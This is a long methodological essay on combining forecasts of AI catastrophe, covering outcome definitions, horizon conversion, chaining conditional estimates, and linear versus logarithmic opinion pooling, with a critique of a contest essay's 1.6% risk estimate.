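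The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting study, asked the same people about two of these outcomes. The median probability of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. The medians for extinction were 0.38% and 3%. Both groups considered extinction four to six times less likely than mass death. Confusing the two would distort a comparison, but by much less than the hundredfold gaps between the most worried and most sceptical forecasters.

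Counting disempowerment as well as extinction can raise an estimate. Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave average priors of 0.03% to 4% for extinction and 16% to 26% for AI control over resources. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration excluded most disempowerment outcomes. Besides extinction, it counted only a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI that seized power, kept the economy running and left ten million people alive would meet neither condition. One critic of the study thought its definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes to expect from AI.

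Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers, and Kauk asked language models, the same question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The researchers' median answer was 5%. The chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity could be higher than 5%, because people might recover from such a disaster and keep control. Dividing the 5% between extinction and disempowerment would require another question. AIRO has separate questions about disempowerment and deaths, which avoids this problem.

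### Converting between horizons

The usual way to convert an estimate from one period to another assumes a constant yearly hazard, meaning the risk is the same each year until the catastrophe happens. If the probability over T years is P, the probability over T′ years is 1 − (1 − P)^(T′/T). Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* uses this formula to turn the tournament's extinction forecasts for 2100 into yearly risks. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year, and the experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,500. For comparison, the page gives 1 in 10,000 a year as the risk people tolerate from an existing dam.

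The formula also helps separate the effects of different definitions. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave a 9.7% chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next ten years. Under a constant hazard, that is about 5% over five years, or 1 − 0.903^(1/2). The Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about four times that figure, and LEAP's 0.3% for 2030 is about a seventeenth of it. This suggests that LEAP's much larger death toll accounts for more of the gap between LEAP and the Delphi study than the Delphi study's inclusion of financial and intangible harms does. The comparison is rough because different people made the three forecasts at different times, and the estimates of Samotsvety's six forecasters ranged from 1% to 40%.

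A constant hazard would be reasonable for a dam whose condition barely changes. We can check whether it suits AI by using forecasters' probabilities for several dates. The table converts the LEAP and AIRO forecasts of an AI catastrophe into average yearly hazards for successive periods.

| Period | LEAP experts | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| From the forecast to the end of 2030 | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.09% | 0.29% |
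| 2051–2100 | 0.06% | 0.14% |

The LEAP medians imply a nearly constant hazard, but AIRO's do not. The Forecasting Research Institute gives AIRO's forecast for the first 12 months as 0.01%. Extending that rate to the end of 2050 would give 0.24%, a twenty-fifth of the 6% that AIRO reports. Comparing a short-range forecast with a long-range one in this way would show a large disagreement, even though both come from the same four models.

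The hazard may rise as AI systems become more capable, then fall once people have learned to control them or a critical transition is over. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the probability of catastrophe is 75% over the 18 months of a rapid takeoff. The constant-hazard formula extends this to 99% over five years, but the extra three and a half years come after the dangerous period in the example.

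Uncertainty about the hazard causes a different error. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 2% risk every year and that it carries none. Their probability of catastrophe over ten years is about 9%. The formula converts this to 51% over 75 years, but the correct probability is 39%, and it can't exceed 50% over any period. Each year without a catastrophe makes the zero-risk case more likely, so the average hazard falls even though the hazard is constant in each case.

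An estimate without a date, such as the AI researchers' 5%, can't go into the formula. Any constant hazard above zero would eventually make catastrophe certain, so a respondent who gives 5% for all time must expect the hazard to fall. The 5% is still an upper limit on the probability of the same outcome by 2050 or 2100.

### Chaining instead of averaging

Even with matching dates, a trend forecast and a threat model may cover different steps on the way to one event. Suppose a trend gives a 40% chance that AI reaches some dangerous capability by 2050, and a threat model gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by then if it does. Averaging the two would give 25%, which is not the probability of anything. The law of total probability is the right way to combine them:

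P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(catastrophe if capability) + P(no capability) × P(catastrophe if no capability)

If a capability has a 40% chance of emerging, and the risk is 10% with it and 0.1% without it, the total risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 0.1%, or about 4.1%. Combining steps this way is called chaining. Pooling combines two estimates of the same quantity, such as two trend forecasts of the 40% or two threat models' estimates of the 10%.

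When the capability arrives matters too. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the LEAP experts' answers imply a chance of artificial general intelligence of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which leaves about 20% for the years between. Suppose its arrival brings a 10% risk of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next decade. Arrival by 2039 would put the whole risk before 2050, contributing 2 percentage points. For later arrivals, on average only about half the risk would fall before 2050, contributing 1 point. The total risk by 2050 is therefore about 3%, not the 4% that comes from multiplying 40% by 10%.

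Some surveys ask about a single step in such a chain. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. To use their answers in an estimate of catastrophe, a forecaster would also need the chance of AI reaching that level by 2027 and the risk that faster progress would bring.

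In its ninth round, LEAP asked experts about something closer to the final outcome, the risk of an AI catastrophe, under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks. If these were the only two possibilities, the forecast without a scenario would have to lie between the two scenario forecasts, and its position would show the probability, q, that the experts gave to rapid progress. For 2050, 2% = q × 5% + (1 − q) × 1%, so q is 25%. The last column of the table gives q for each date.

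| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario given | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

Both scenarios describe AI in 2030, so all three rows should imply the same chance of rapid progress. The 38% in the last row shows that the calculation is only an illustration.

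The calculation that gives rapid progress a 25% chance leaves out every scenario between slow and rapid. Suppose a moderate scenario carried a 2% risk by 2050. The overall risk would then be 2% if the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress were 30%, 60% and 10%, but also if they were 60%, 20% and 20%. The 25% is better read as an upper limit on the chance of rapid progress, provided that no intermediate scenario is safer than the slow one.

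In LEAP's first round, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to judge in 2030 that progress had been rapid. This figure is close to the 25% but doesn't confirm it, because it is an expected share of panellists rather than a probability. An expert could give this answer while being certain that most of the panel would not judge progress to have been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the figure as a probability, then corrected its report after readers objected.

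Medians cause a further problem, because they need not obey the law of total probability even when every respondent does. Consider three people who all put the risk under slow progress at 1%:

| Person | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 4.9% |
| B | 50% | 1% | 1.0% |
| C | 90% | 5% | 4.6% |
| Median | 50% | 5% | 4.6% |

Each person's overall risk follows from their other answers. But applying the law of total probability to the medians gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1%, or 3%, instead of 4.6%. Combining each person's answers before pooling the totals avoids this discrepancy. This requires the individual responses, which published medians don't provide.

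Conditional forecasts are enough for chaining, but they don't show what would happen if someone changed the condition. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example from elections. A party may be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a weak economy after its victory doesn't mean the victory would cause it. Similarly, the LEAP experts put the risk by 2050 five times as high under rapid progress, but this doesn't imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Rapid progress may be more likely in worlds where states are racing each other and regulation is weak, and those conditions could be dangerous in themselves.

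The Delphi figures are also conditional, since they assume no new safeguards. Under that assumption, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, but they put it at 12% if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely would average these to about 17%, which is the figure to compare with another forecaster's unconditional estimate of the same harm.

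## Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds

A forecaster can pool estimates from two sources once both have estimated the same event, by the same date and under the same assumptions. If one source gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and the other gives 0.1%, an equal-weight average of the probabilities (the linear pool) is about 5%, while an equal-weight average of the log odds (the logarithmic pool) gives about 1%. Mathematicians and philosophers have mostly compared the two rules by asking which general conditions, or axioms, a good rule should meet, and neither rule meets all the plausible ones.

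### The two formulas

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the probabilities that n sources give the event, and let w₁, …, wₙ be the sources' weights, which are zero or more and add up to 1. The linear pool P is

P = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool averages the log odds instead:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

With equal weights, the linear pool of 10% and 0.1% is 5.05%. For the logarithmic pool, the mean of the log odds, −2.20 and −6.91, is −4.55. This corresponds to odds of about 1 to 95, or a probability of 1.04%.

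| Weight on the 10% estimate | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.6% | 0.32% |
| 50% | 5.05% | 1.04% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 3.3% |

The logarithmic pool would reach 5.05% only if the higher estimate had 84% of the weight.

When there are more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool still averages the probabilities of each outcome. The logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities of each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Many writers therefore call it geometric pooling. The method also works for a yes-or-no event. The geometric mean of 10% and 0.1% is 1%, and that of 90% and 99.9% is 94.8%. These add up to 95.8%, and dividing 1% by 95.8% gives 1.04% again.

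### The conditions that only linear pools meet

The best-known argument for the linear pool rests on two conditions, which Dietrich and List explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014). Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the probabilities that the sources give to that event. Unanimity preservation requires the pool to match the sources if they agree about everything. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that linear pools are the only rules that meet both conditions when there are more than two possible outcomes.

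Roughly, the reason is that if two outcomes can't both happen, the pooled probability that one or the other happens must equal the sum of their pooled probabilities. A rule that pools each event separately can meet this requirement only by multiplying each source's probability by a fixed weight and adding the results. Unanimity then requires the weights to sum to 1.

This argument doesn't apply when there are only two outcomes, because a source's probability for "yes" determines its probability for "no", so the logarithmic pool also meets both conditions. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer 5.05% to 1.04% if the only question is whether an AI catastrophe will happen. It becomes relevant when the forecaster also wants to know what kind of catastrophe to expect.

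Dietrich and List point out that eventwise independence lets a panel pool its answers one question at a time, and prevents an organiser from changing the pooled answer to one question by adding or dropping others. They also list objections. For example, it seems odd that the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should ignore each source's separate probabilities for snow and for wind.

The condition also prevents a forecaster from giving each expert more weight on that expert's own subject. Suppose a biosecurity expert gives 4% to a catastrophe from an AI-assisted pandemic, 1% to one from loss of control over AI, and 95% to neither. An expert on AI control gives 1%, 9% and 90%. If each expert gets 80% of the weight on their own subject, the linear pools for the two catastrophes are 3.4% and 7.4%. Weighting the experts equally on "neither" gives 92.5%, so the three probabilities add up to 103.3%.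 The forecaster could set "neither" to the remaining 89.2% instead, but that is lower than either expert's estimate.

### The linear pool as a mixture

The linear pool also follows more directly from the law of total probability. Suppose the two sources are rival models of how AI will develop, and a forecaster thinks that one of them is right and that each is equally likely to be. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or 5.05%. The weights are the forecaster's probabilities that each model is right, which is why the sceptic's exact figure hardly affects the result.

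This reading also explains why a linear pool can link two events that both sources consider unrelated. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* gives an example with a biased coin and the weather. Bill gives heads 25% and rain 70%, and Sue gives heads 60% and rain 40%. Both consider the two unrelated. Their linear pools are 42.5% for heads and 55% for rain, which multiply to 23.4%, but the linear pool of their probabilities for heads and rain together is 20.75%.

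Elkin and Pettigrew show that if Bill and Sue keep treating the events as independent, a bookmaker can buy from them a set of $1,000 bets on which they are certain to lose $52.50. They could avoid the loss by giving up independence, and on the mixture reading they should, because heads would be evidence that Sue has the right model, and Sue thinks rain is less likely than Bill does.

### Updating before or after pooling

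The same effect appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose researchers discover something ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. A forecaster could update each source's estimate and then pool them, or pool the old estimates and then update the result. If the weights stay equal, the final probability under linear pooling depends on the order.

| Rule, with equal weights | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
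|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.8% | 34.7% |
| Logarithmic | 9.5% | 9.5% |

A rule that gives the same answer in either order is externally Bayesian. The logarithmic pool has this property because evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log odds. Here it adds ln 10, or 2.30, to each source's log odds, so the weighted average also rises by 2.30. Dietrich and List consider the property important because, without it, someone could change a group's opinion by choosing when to disclose information. Some rules whose weights vary with the sources' opinions also have this property.

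Elkin and Pettigrew give a 1964 theorem of Madansky's showing that a linear pool with fixed weights rarely passes the test. Averaging before updating on the evidence gives the same result as averaging afterwards only if one source has all the weight, the sources agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on the probability of the event given the evidence.

But a forecaster who treats the sources as rival models should update the weights too. In the example, the discovery was more probable under the 10% source, because that source assigned a higher probability to catastrophe. Its weight should therefore rise from 50% to 65%. Pooling the updated estimates of 52.6% and 1.0% with the new weights gives 34.7%, the same result as pooling first and then updating. Raiffa proved in 1968 that the two orders always agree if each source's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the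 probability it had assigned to the evidence.

Elkin and Pettigrew defend the change of weights with an example of two equally expert racegoers. Daniel thought it very likely that a particular horse had won yesterday's race, and Fang thought it very unlikely. Once they learn that it won, Daniel has the better record, so his opinion about today's race should count for more. Failing the test is therefore a fault in always using equal weights, and not necessarily in linear pooling itself.

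### Averaging evidence and matching a score

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe the logarithmic pool as averaging the experts' evidence. Evidence adds to a person's log odds, so if two people share a prior, averaging their log odds keeps that prior and averages their evidence.

Suppose both sources started from a prior of 1%, or log odds of −4.60. Evidence then moved one up by 2.40 to reach 10% and the other down by 2.31 to reach 0.1%. The average shift is +0.04, so the pooled estimate is 1.04%, just above the prior. On this reading the two sources' evidence nearly cancels out, whereas on the mixture reading there is still an even chance that the 10% source is right.

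Averaging makes most sense if the sources interpret the same evidence differently. If they have separate evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling, which adds up their evidence.

Neyman and Roughgarden also connect each pool to a proper scoring rule. They consider the difference between the score a forecaster would get if the event happens and the score if it doesn't. Under the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score, this difference is a linear function of the stated probability, so averaging it across experts gives the linear pool. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is the log odds, so averaging it gives the logarithmic pool.

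They prove that the matching pool gives the best guaranteed improvement over picking one expert at random, with each expert's chance equal to their weight. For estimates of 10% and 0.1%, the average logarithmic penalty of the two sources is 4.605 if the catastrophe happens and 0.053 if it doesn't. The logarithmic pool's penalty is 0.043 lower in either case. The linear pool's penalty is 1.62 lower if the catastrophe happens but only 0.001 lower if it doesn't.

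This makes the logarithmic pool the safest choice for someone who cares about the logarithmic score and wants a guarantee, but it may not be the most accurate choice on average. That depends on how often such events happen. The result also turns the disagreement about pools into one about scores, and so about whether the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters.

### Zeros and the division of outcomes

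The logarithmic pool is extremely sensitive to probabilities at or near zero. Zero has log odds of minus infinity, so if any source with positive weight gives zero, the pooled probability is zero regardless of the other estimates. Pooling estimates of one in a million and 10% with equal weights gives about 0.03%.

Real surveys contain such answers. At least about one in twenty of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues must have given zero to extinction or disempowerment, because the middle 90% of answers started at zero. The mean answer was 16.2%, but the logarithmic pool of all the answers would be zero. If anyone had also answered 100%, the pool would be undefined. An analyst could replace the zeros with a small positive number, but the result depends on the number chosen. If 5% of the answers were zeros, replacing them with 0.1% would give pooled odds about 40% higher than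 replacing them with one in a million.

A veto can be useful if the zeros come from conclusive evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling* describes two people who want to know how two coin tosses turned out. They agree at first on the probability of each of the four possible sequences. One then sees that the first toss was heads, and the other sees that the second was tails. Together, their evidence shows that the sequence was heads then tails. The logarithmic pool gives this sequence 100%, because every other sequence has been ruled out by at least one of them. With the starting probabilities in the example, the linear pool gives it only a third and spreads the rest over two sequences that can't have happened.

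In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) prove a general version of this result. If people share a prior, receive only true information that rules out some possibilities, and report their probabilities for every possible state of the world, the logarithmic pool matches what someone with all their evidence would believe. The linear pool can match it only if everyone has the same information.

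Pettigrew and Weisberg think this gives the logarithmic pool only limited support. Other rules, including one based on the harmonic mean, do equally well in the same situation. People with different priors may also want to learn from each other's evidence without adopting a compromise between their priors. And if someone reports a probability for every possible sequence, the zeros show what that person saw, so it would be easier just to ask. The conditions are also far from those of AI forecasting, where sources usually report one number and a zero more likely reflects confidence or rounding than a conclusive observation.

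The other drawback of the logarithmic pool is that its result depends on how the forecaster divides up the outcomes. Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate this with two people who both give a 50% chance of no rain. One thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain, and the other thinks the reverse. The pooled chance of no rain is 50% if the outcomes are "rain" and "no rain", but about 51.5% if "rain" is split into "heavy rain" and "light rain".

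The effect can be much larger for AI risk. Suppose two sources both give a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. One attributes 9 percentage points to loss of control and 1 to misuse, and the other does the reverse. Logarithmic pooling of the yes-or-no question gives 10%. If the forecaster instead pools the three outcomes (loss of control, misuse and neither), the geometric means are 3%, 3% and 90%. Rescaling these to sum to 100% gives 3.125% for each kind of catastrophe, so the total risk falls to 6.25%.

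The total probability of catastrophe falls because the sources disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, and the geometric mean is lower when sources disagree. If they disagreed in a similar way about what a safe future would look like, and those futures were listed as separate outcomes, the total would rise instead. The linear pool gives 10% in every case. A forecaster who uses the logarithmic pool therefore needs to justify the list of outcomes as well as the weights.

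### The level at which to pool

Pettigrew and Weisberg's main example shows how much can depend on what a forecaster pools. Two people want to know a coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. Both initially consider every bias equally likely. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Someone who had seen all 200 tosses would think the bias was close to 50%.

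The linear pool of their opinions about the bias has two peaks, near 30% and 70%, and makes 50% look very unlikely. Both samples are genuine evidence about the same coin, but the mixture reading assumes that one is right and the other is wrong. The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 50%. It is exactly what someone would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, so its peak is in the right place, but it reflects only half the evidence in the two samples.

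The loss of evidence grows with the number of people. If 50 people pool their opinions this way with equal weights, the result reflects only one fiftieth of all their tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg use this to explain some simulations by Igor Douven, in which groups became more accurate when their members overreacted to their own tosses. The overreaction made up for some of the evidence that pooling discarded. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's own simulations, groups of 50 did best with strong overreaction and groups of five with ordinary Bayesian updating.

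People could instead pool their probabilities that the next toss will land heads. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that the linear pool of these probabilities can give the same forecast as the logarithmic pool of opinions about the coin's bias. The two forecasts match if the samples are the same size and the shared prior is a beta distribution, such as the uniform distribution.

The result can be applied to estimates of 10% and 0.1%. Suppose two people start with a uniform prior and each see 998 tosses. One sees 99 heads and gives 10% for the next toss, and the other sees none and gives 0.1%. (Samples this different would normally make people suspect that there were two coins, but the arithmetic is the same.)

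| Method | Chance of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool of the two forecasts | 1.04% |
| Linear pool of the two forecasts | 5.05% |
| Logarithmic pool of opinions about the bias | 5.05% |
| Updating on all 1,996 tosses | 5.01% |

The logarithmic pool gives 1.04% when it combines forecasts and 5.05% when it combines opinions about the bias. The second figure is very close to the answer that uses all the evidence. These results show that an argument for averaging log odds about an underlying cause doesn't automatically support averaging the log odds of the final event. They don't show that pooling opinions about the bias is better for AI risk, because nobody has a sample of civilisations that developed advanced AI.

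Threat models raise the same choice. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his report each gave probabilities for six premises. Carlsmith's multiply to 5.1% and the superforecasters' to 0.2%. A forecaster could pool these two products, or pool the probabilities for each premise and then multiply the six results.

| Rule, with equal weights | Pool the totals | Pool each premise, then multiply |
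|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Logarithmic | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The linear result is about two and a half times the logarithmic one when the forecaster pools the totals, but only about a quarter higher when the forecaster pools each premise. Pooling each premise instead of the totals raises the logarithmic result by more than half. This is a bigger difference here than the choice of rule makes when pooling by premise.

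Whether to pool the totals or the individual premises depends on how the sources could be right. If either Carlsmith's or the superforecasters' picture of the future is right as a whole, the forecaster should take the linear pool of the totals. Equal weights on every premise would then be a mistake. The superforecasters thought the first three premises were twice as likely to all be true as Carlsmith did, so if those premises turned out to be true, the superforecasters should get about two-thirds of the weight on the rest. But if Carlsmith could be right about alignment difficulty while the superforecasters are right about disempowerment, pooling by premise makes more sense, because it allows for combinations that neither proposed.

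### Does the linear pool have an epistemic justification?

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a fair representation of a group's members, but not epistemically, as a way to reflect their evidence or tend towards the truth. Their main reason is that linear pools don't incorporate information properly. If the sources share their evidence, a linear pool with fixed weights isn't externally Bayesian, and if they have separate evidence, it doesn't add that evidence up.

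The mixture reading is a counterexample to the general claim. If a forecaster believes that exactly one of several models is right, the linear pool follows from the laws of probability, without any appeal to fairness. Dietrich and List's objection still applies to anyone who keeps the weights fixed as evidence comes in, or who treats people as rival models when each of them has part of the evidence, as in the coin example.

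Elkin and Pettigrew offer two arguments from accuracy. One is a theorem of Pettigrew's about a large family of proper scoring rules that includes the Brier score. Under these rules, there is an alternative that every member of a group expects to be more accurate than the group's pooled probabilities if and only if those probabilities are not a linear pool of the members' probabilities.

For a single yes-or-no event, this argument doesn't favor either rule. Any number between 0.1% and 10% is a linear pool with some set of weights, and 1.04% is the linear pool that gives the 10% estimate a weight of 9.5%. The argument does count against the logarithmic pool when there are more outcomes. In the example with loss of control and misuse, the linear pool of 5%, 5% and 90% has a better expected Brier score than the logarithmic pool of 3.1%, 3.1% and 93.75% under either source's probabilities. But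 this only shows that the members would prefer the linear pool given their current beliefs. If their combined evidence supports something that none of them believes, their expectations are a poor guide to accuracy. Elkin and Pettigrew recommend the condition mainly for cases where a group has to stand behind the result, which is close to a procedural reason.

Their other argument concerns squared error. The equal-weight linear pool always has a smaller squared error than its sources do on average, unless they all agree, and it is the only pool with this guarantee. For estimates of 10% and 0.1%, the pool's Brier score is 0.00245 lower than the sources' average, whether or not the catastrophe happens. This is a real epistemic advantage, but it depends on the choice of score, since Neyman and Roughgarden prove a matching result for the logarithmic pool and the logarithmic score. The guarantee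 is also only relative to a source picked at random, and a forecaster who knows which source is better could do better than the pool.

Elkin and Pettigrew report another result that counts against linear pooling. If two experts might disagree, someone with no opinion of their own cannot consistently plan to adopt an expert's probability after hearing from one expert and the linear pool after hearing from both. Suppose the person hears 10% from one expert and adopts it. They must then expect their own probability to stay at 10% on average once they hear from the other expert. Since they will adopt the average of the two answers, they must also expect the other expert to give 10% on average. The same must be true whichever expert they hear from first and whatever that expert's answer is, which is possible only if the two experts are certain to agree. Zhang has shown that many other pooling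 rules fail in the same way, so the result is a problem for treating pools as experts in general.

Dietrich and List's claim is therefore too strong, although it is a fair criticism of averaging people's probabilities with fixed weights without considering where the numbers came from. A forecaster can justify reporting 5.05% for the two sources by treating them as two equally likely models or two equally large samples, and can justify 1.04% as a compromise between two readings of the same evidence.

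## Which average suits AI risk

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging log odds made a sixfold difference to a 2022 estimate of AI risk. Alex Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe, if someone builds one, at about 1.6%. That figure is the mean of the log odds of 5,000 simulated risks, converted back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same risks is about 9.7%.

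Bates, who also posts as Froolow, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for changing its views on AI. The fund's estimate was 15%, and it had named 3% as low enough to cause a major shift in its plans. An answer of 1.6% would be low enough, but 9.7% would not.

### How the essay reached 1.6%

Bates adapted Carlsmith's six premises to the contest question by assuming that someone builds AGI, dropping the 2070 deadline, and adding a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AGI to cause a catastrophe. Bates then surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert.

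| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
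| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% |
| Direct estimate of the total | 23.2% |

Multiplying the averages hides how much the respondents disagreed. To account for this, Bates borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picks one survey answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplies the answers, which may come from six different people. Bates repeated this 5,000 times to get a spread of possible risk levels.

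The spread is concentrated at low values because a single low answer greatly reduces the product. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them becomes 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate.

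### The argument for the arithmetic mean

Several readers accepted the spread but rejected the 1.6%. One of them worked at the FTX Foundation, the Future Fund's parent body, though not on the contest. Their argument has four premises:

1. Each simulated figure is a possible value of the true chance of catastrophe, and only one value is correct.
2. The share of simulations with a given value is the probability that this value is correct.
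3. Someone who knew that the true chance was 35% should give catastrophe a probability of 35%.
4. By the law of total probability, someone who doesn't know the true chance should multiply each possible value by the probability that it is correct, then add up the results.

The sum is the arithmetic mean, 9.7%. Bates's essay gives probabilities that "we live in" a world with a given level of risk, which supports the two premises about what the spread means. The other two premises are hard to deny.

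One reader showed that 1.6% can't be right on this reading. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulations, so even if it were zero in all the others, the overall probability of catastrophe would be at least 7.6% × 35%, or about 2.7%.

In another example from the discussion, someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it. Some of the balls are dangerous. The table gives both averages for three ways of filling the urns.

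| Urns | Arithmetic mean | Mean of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Half have 9.9% dangerous balls, half have 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Half have 1%, half have 19% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Nine in ten have 0.1%, one in ten has 99.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

Repeating the whole procedure many times would produce a dangerous ball 10% of the time in all three cases. Averaging the log odds gives the wrong answer whenever the urns differ much.

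The original method suited the Fermi paradox because that question is about a number of civilisations. Bates quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none, so the average is a poor guide to what humans should expect to see. With AI, the simulated quantity is already a probability of the event in question, and its arithmetic mean is the overall probability.

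Bates replied that any average hides useful information, and gave the example of a house with a 10% yearly risk of fire. Suppose the owner learns that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area, and that those houses have a 50% risk while the others have 1%. The owner would want to find out who wired the house, then either sell it or stop worrying. The example is a good reason to look at the whole spread, and to spend money on finding out whether the AI risk is high or low, but it doesn't support averaging log odds. For the overall risk to be 10%, the bad electrician must have wired about 18% of the houses. The mean of the log odds would then give 2.3%, and an insurer who charged for a 2.3% risk would go bankrupt.

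Another reader doubted that an AI catastrophe has an objective "true chance" the way a biased coin does. If it doesn't, the spread can only describe someone's uncertainty about what to believe. That person still has to combine the possibilities into one degree of belief, and the law of total probability again gives the arithmetic mean.

### Chances or opinions?

The best defence of averaging log odds is that the simulated figures aren't possible values of the true chance, because the inputs were survey answers. A respondent who gives 1% has presumably already averaged over several possible worlds, rather than describing one in which the risk is 1%. The law of total probability applies only when exactly one of the possibilities must be true, so it doesn't determine how to combine two people's considered judgements.

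Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, had already drawn this distinction in a guide to pooling, which recommended averaging log odds by default but averaging probabilities when the estimates come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. For example, one forecast might assume that transformative AI will come from today's kind of language model and another that it will come from emulated brains. Some readers thought the default applied to Bates's data because they came from a survey of opinions.

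But the 5,000 simulated figures aren't opinions either. Each is the product of answers that may come from six different people, so it may describe a view that nobody holds. Pooling opinions requires combining what each respondent believed. Bates provided the figures for this when a reader asked how much the random mixing of answers mattered.

| Figures combined | Arithmetic mean | Mean of log odds |
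|---|---|---|
| Answers to each step, with the six averages then multiplied | About 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Each respondent's own product | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| 5,000 products of randomly mixed answers | 9.7% | 1.6% |

The arithmetic mean is 9.7% in both rows because the computer picks the answers independently, which makes the mean of the products equal the product of the means, apart from sampling error. The simulation therefore did not lower the arithmetic mean, and the fall from 9.7% to 1.6% came entirely from switching to log odds. Averaging the log odds before multiplying gives 18.7%, nearly twelve times the figure for averaging afterwards.

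The arithmetic mean of the respondents' own products was 17.3%, almost twice the mean for mixed answers. This is probably because people who were worried about one step tended to be worried about others, and mixing breaks up these consistent views, although missing answers may explain part of the difference. Bates accepted that mixing might have lowered the result by about half, but didn't think this mattered much when the estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

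Mixing forecasters' answers across steps can greatly change the average. One reader imagined two forecasters, one who gives each of the six steps a 10% probability and another who gives each 99%. Multiplying the steps gives totals of one in a million and 94%, and the linear pool (arithmetic mean) of those totals is 47%. If a computer instead generated many forecasts by randomly choosing one of the two forecasters' answers for each step, the arithmetic mean of the totals would be only 2.6%. The 47% makes more sense if one of the two forecasters is right about AI as a whole.

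If the figures are possible values of the true probability, the combined estimate should be 9.7%, or 17.3% if each respondent's view is right or wrong as a whole. If they are opinions, it should be 2.3%, or 23.2% from pooling the respondents' direct estimates by log odds. None of these approaches supports 1.6%.

The gap between 2.3% and 23.2% is also a reason to doubt the data. Both figures are log-odds means of the same people's views on the same question, yet they differ by a factor of ten. A few people whose answers multiplied to a very small probability could have pulled the 2.3% down, and the usual problems with staged estimates may also have contributed. Until someone explains the gap, it adds more uncertainty to the estimate than the choice of average does.

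### How the rules score on other questions

Sevilla argues for log odds mainly on grounds of accuracy. The table lists the results that allow a direct comparison of pooling rules on questions whose answers are now known. All are Brier scores, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Test | Arithmetic mean | Mean of log odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaver, before discussion | 0.219 | 0.215 | |
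| Seaver, after discussion | 0.212 | 0.222 | |
| Metaculus, 847 questions, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.134 |
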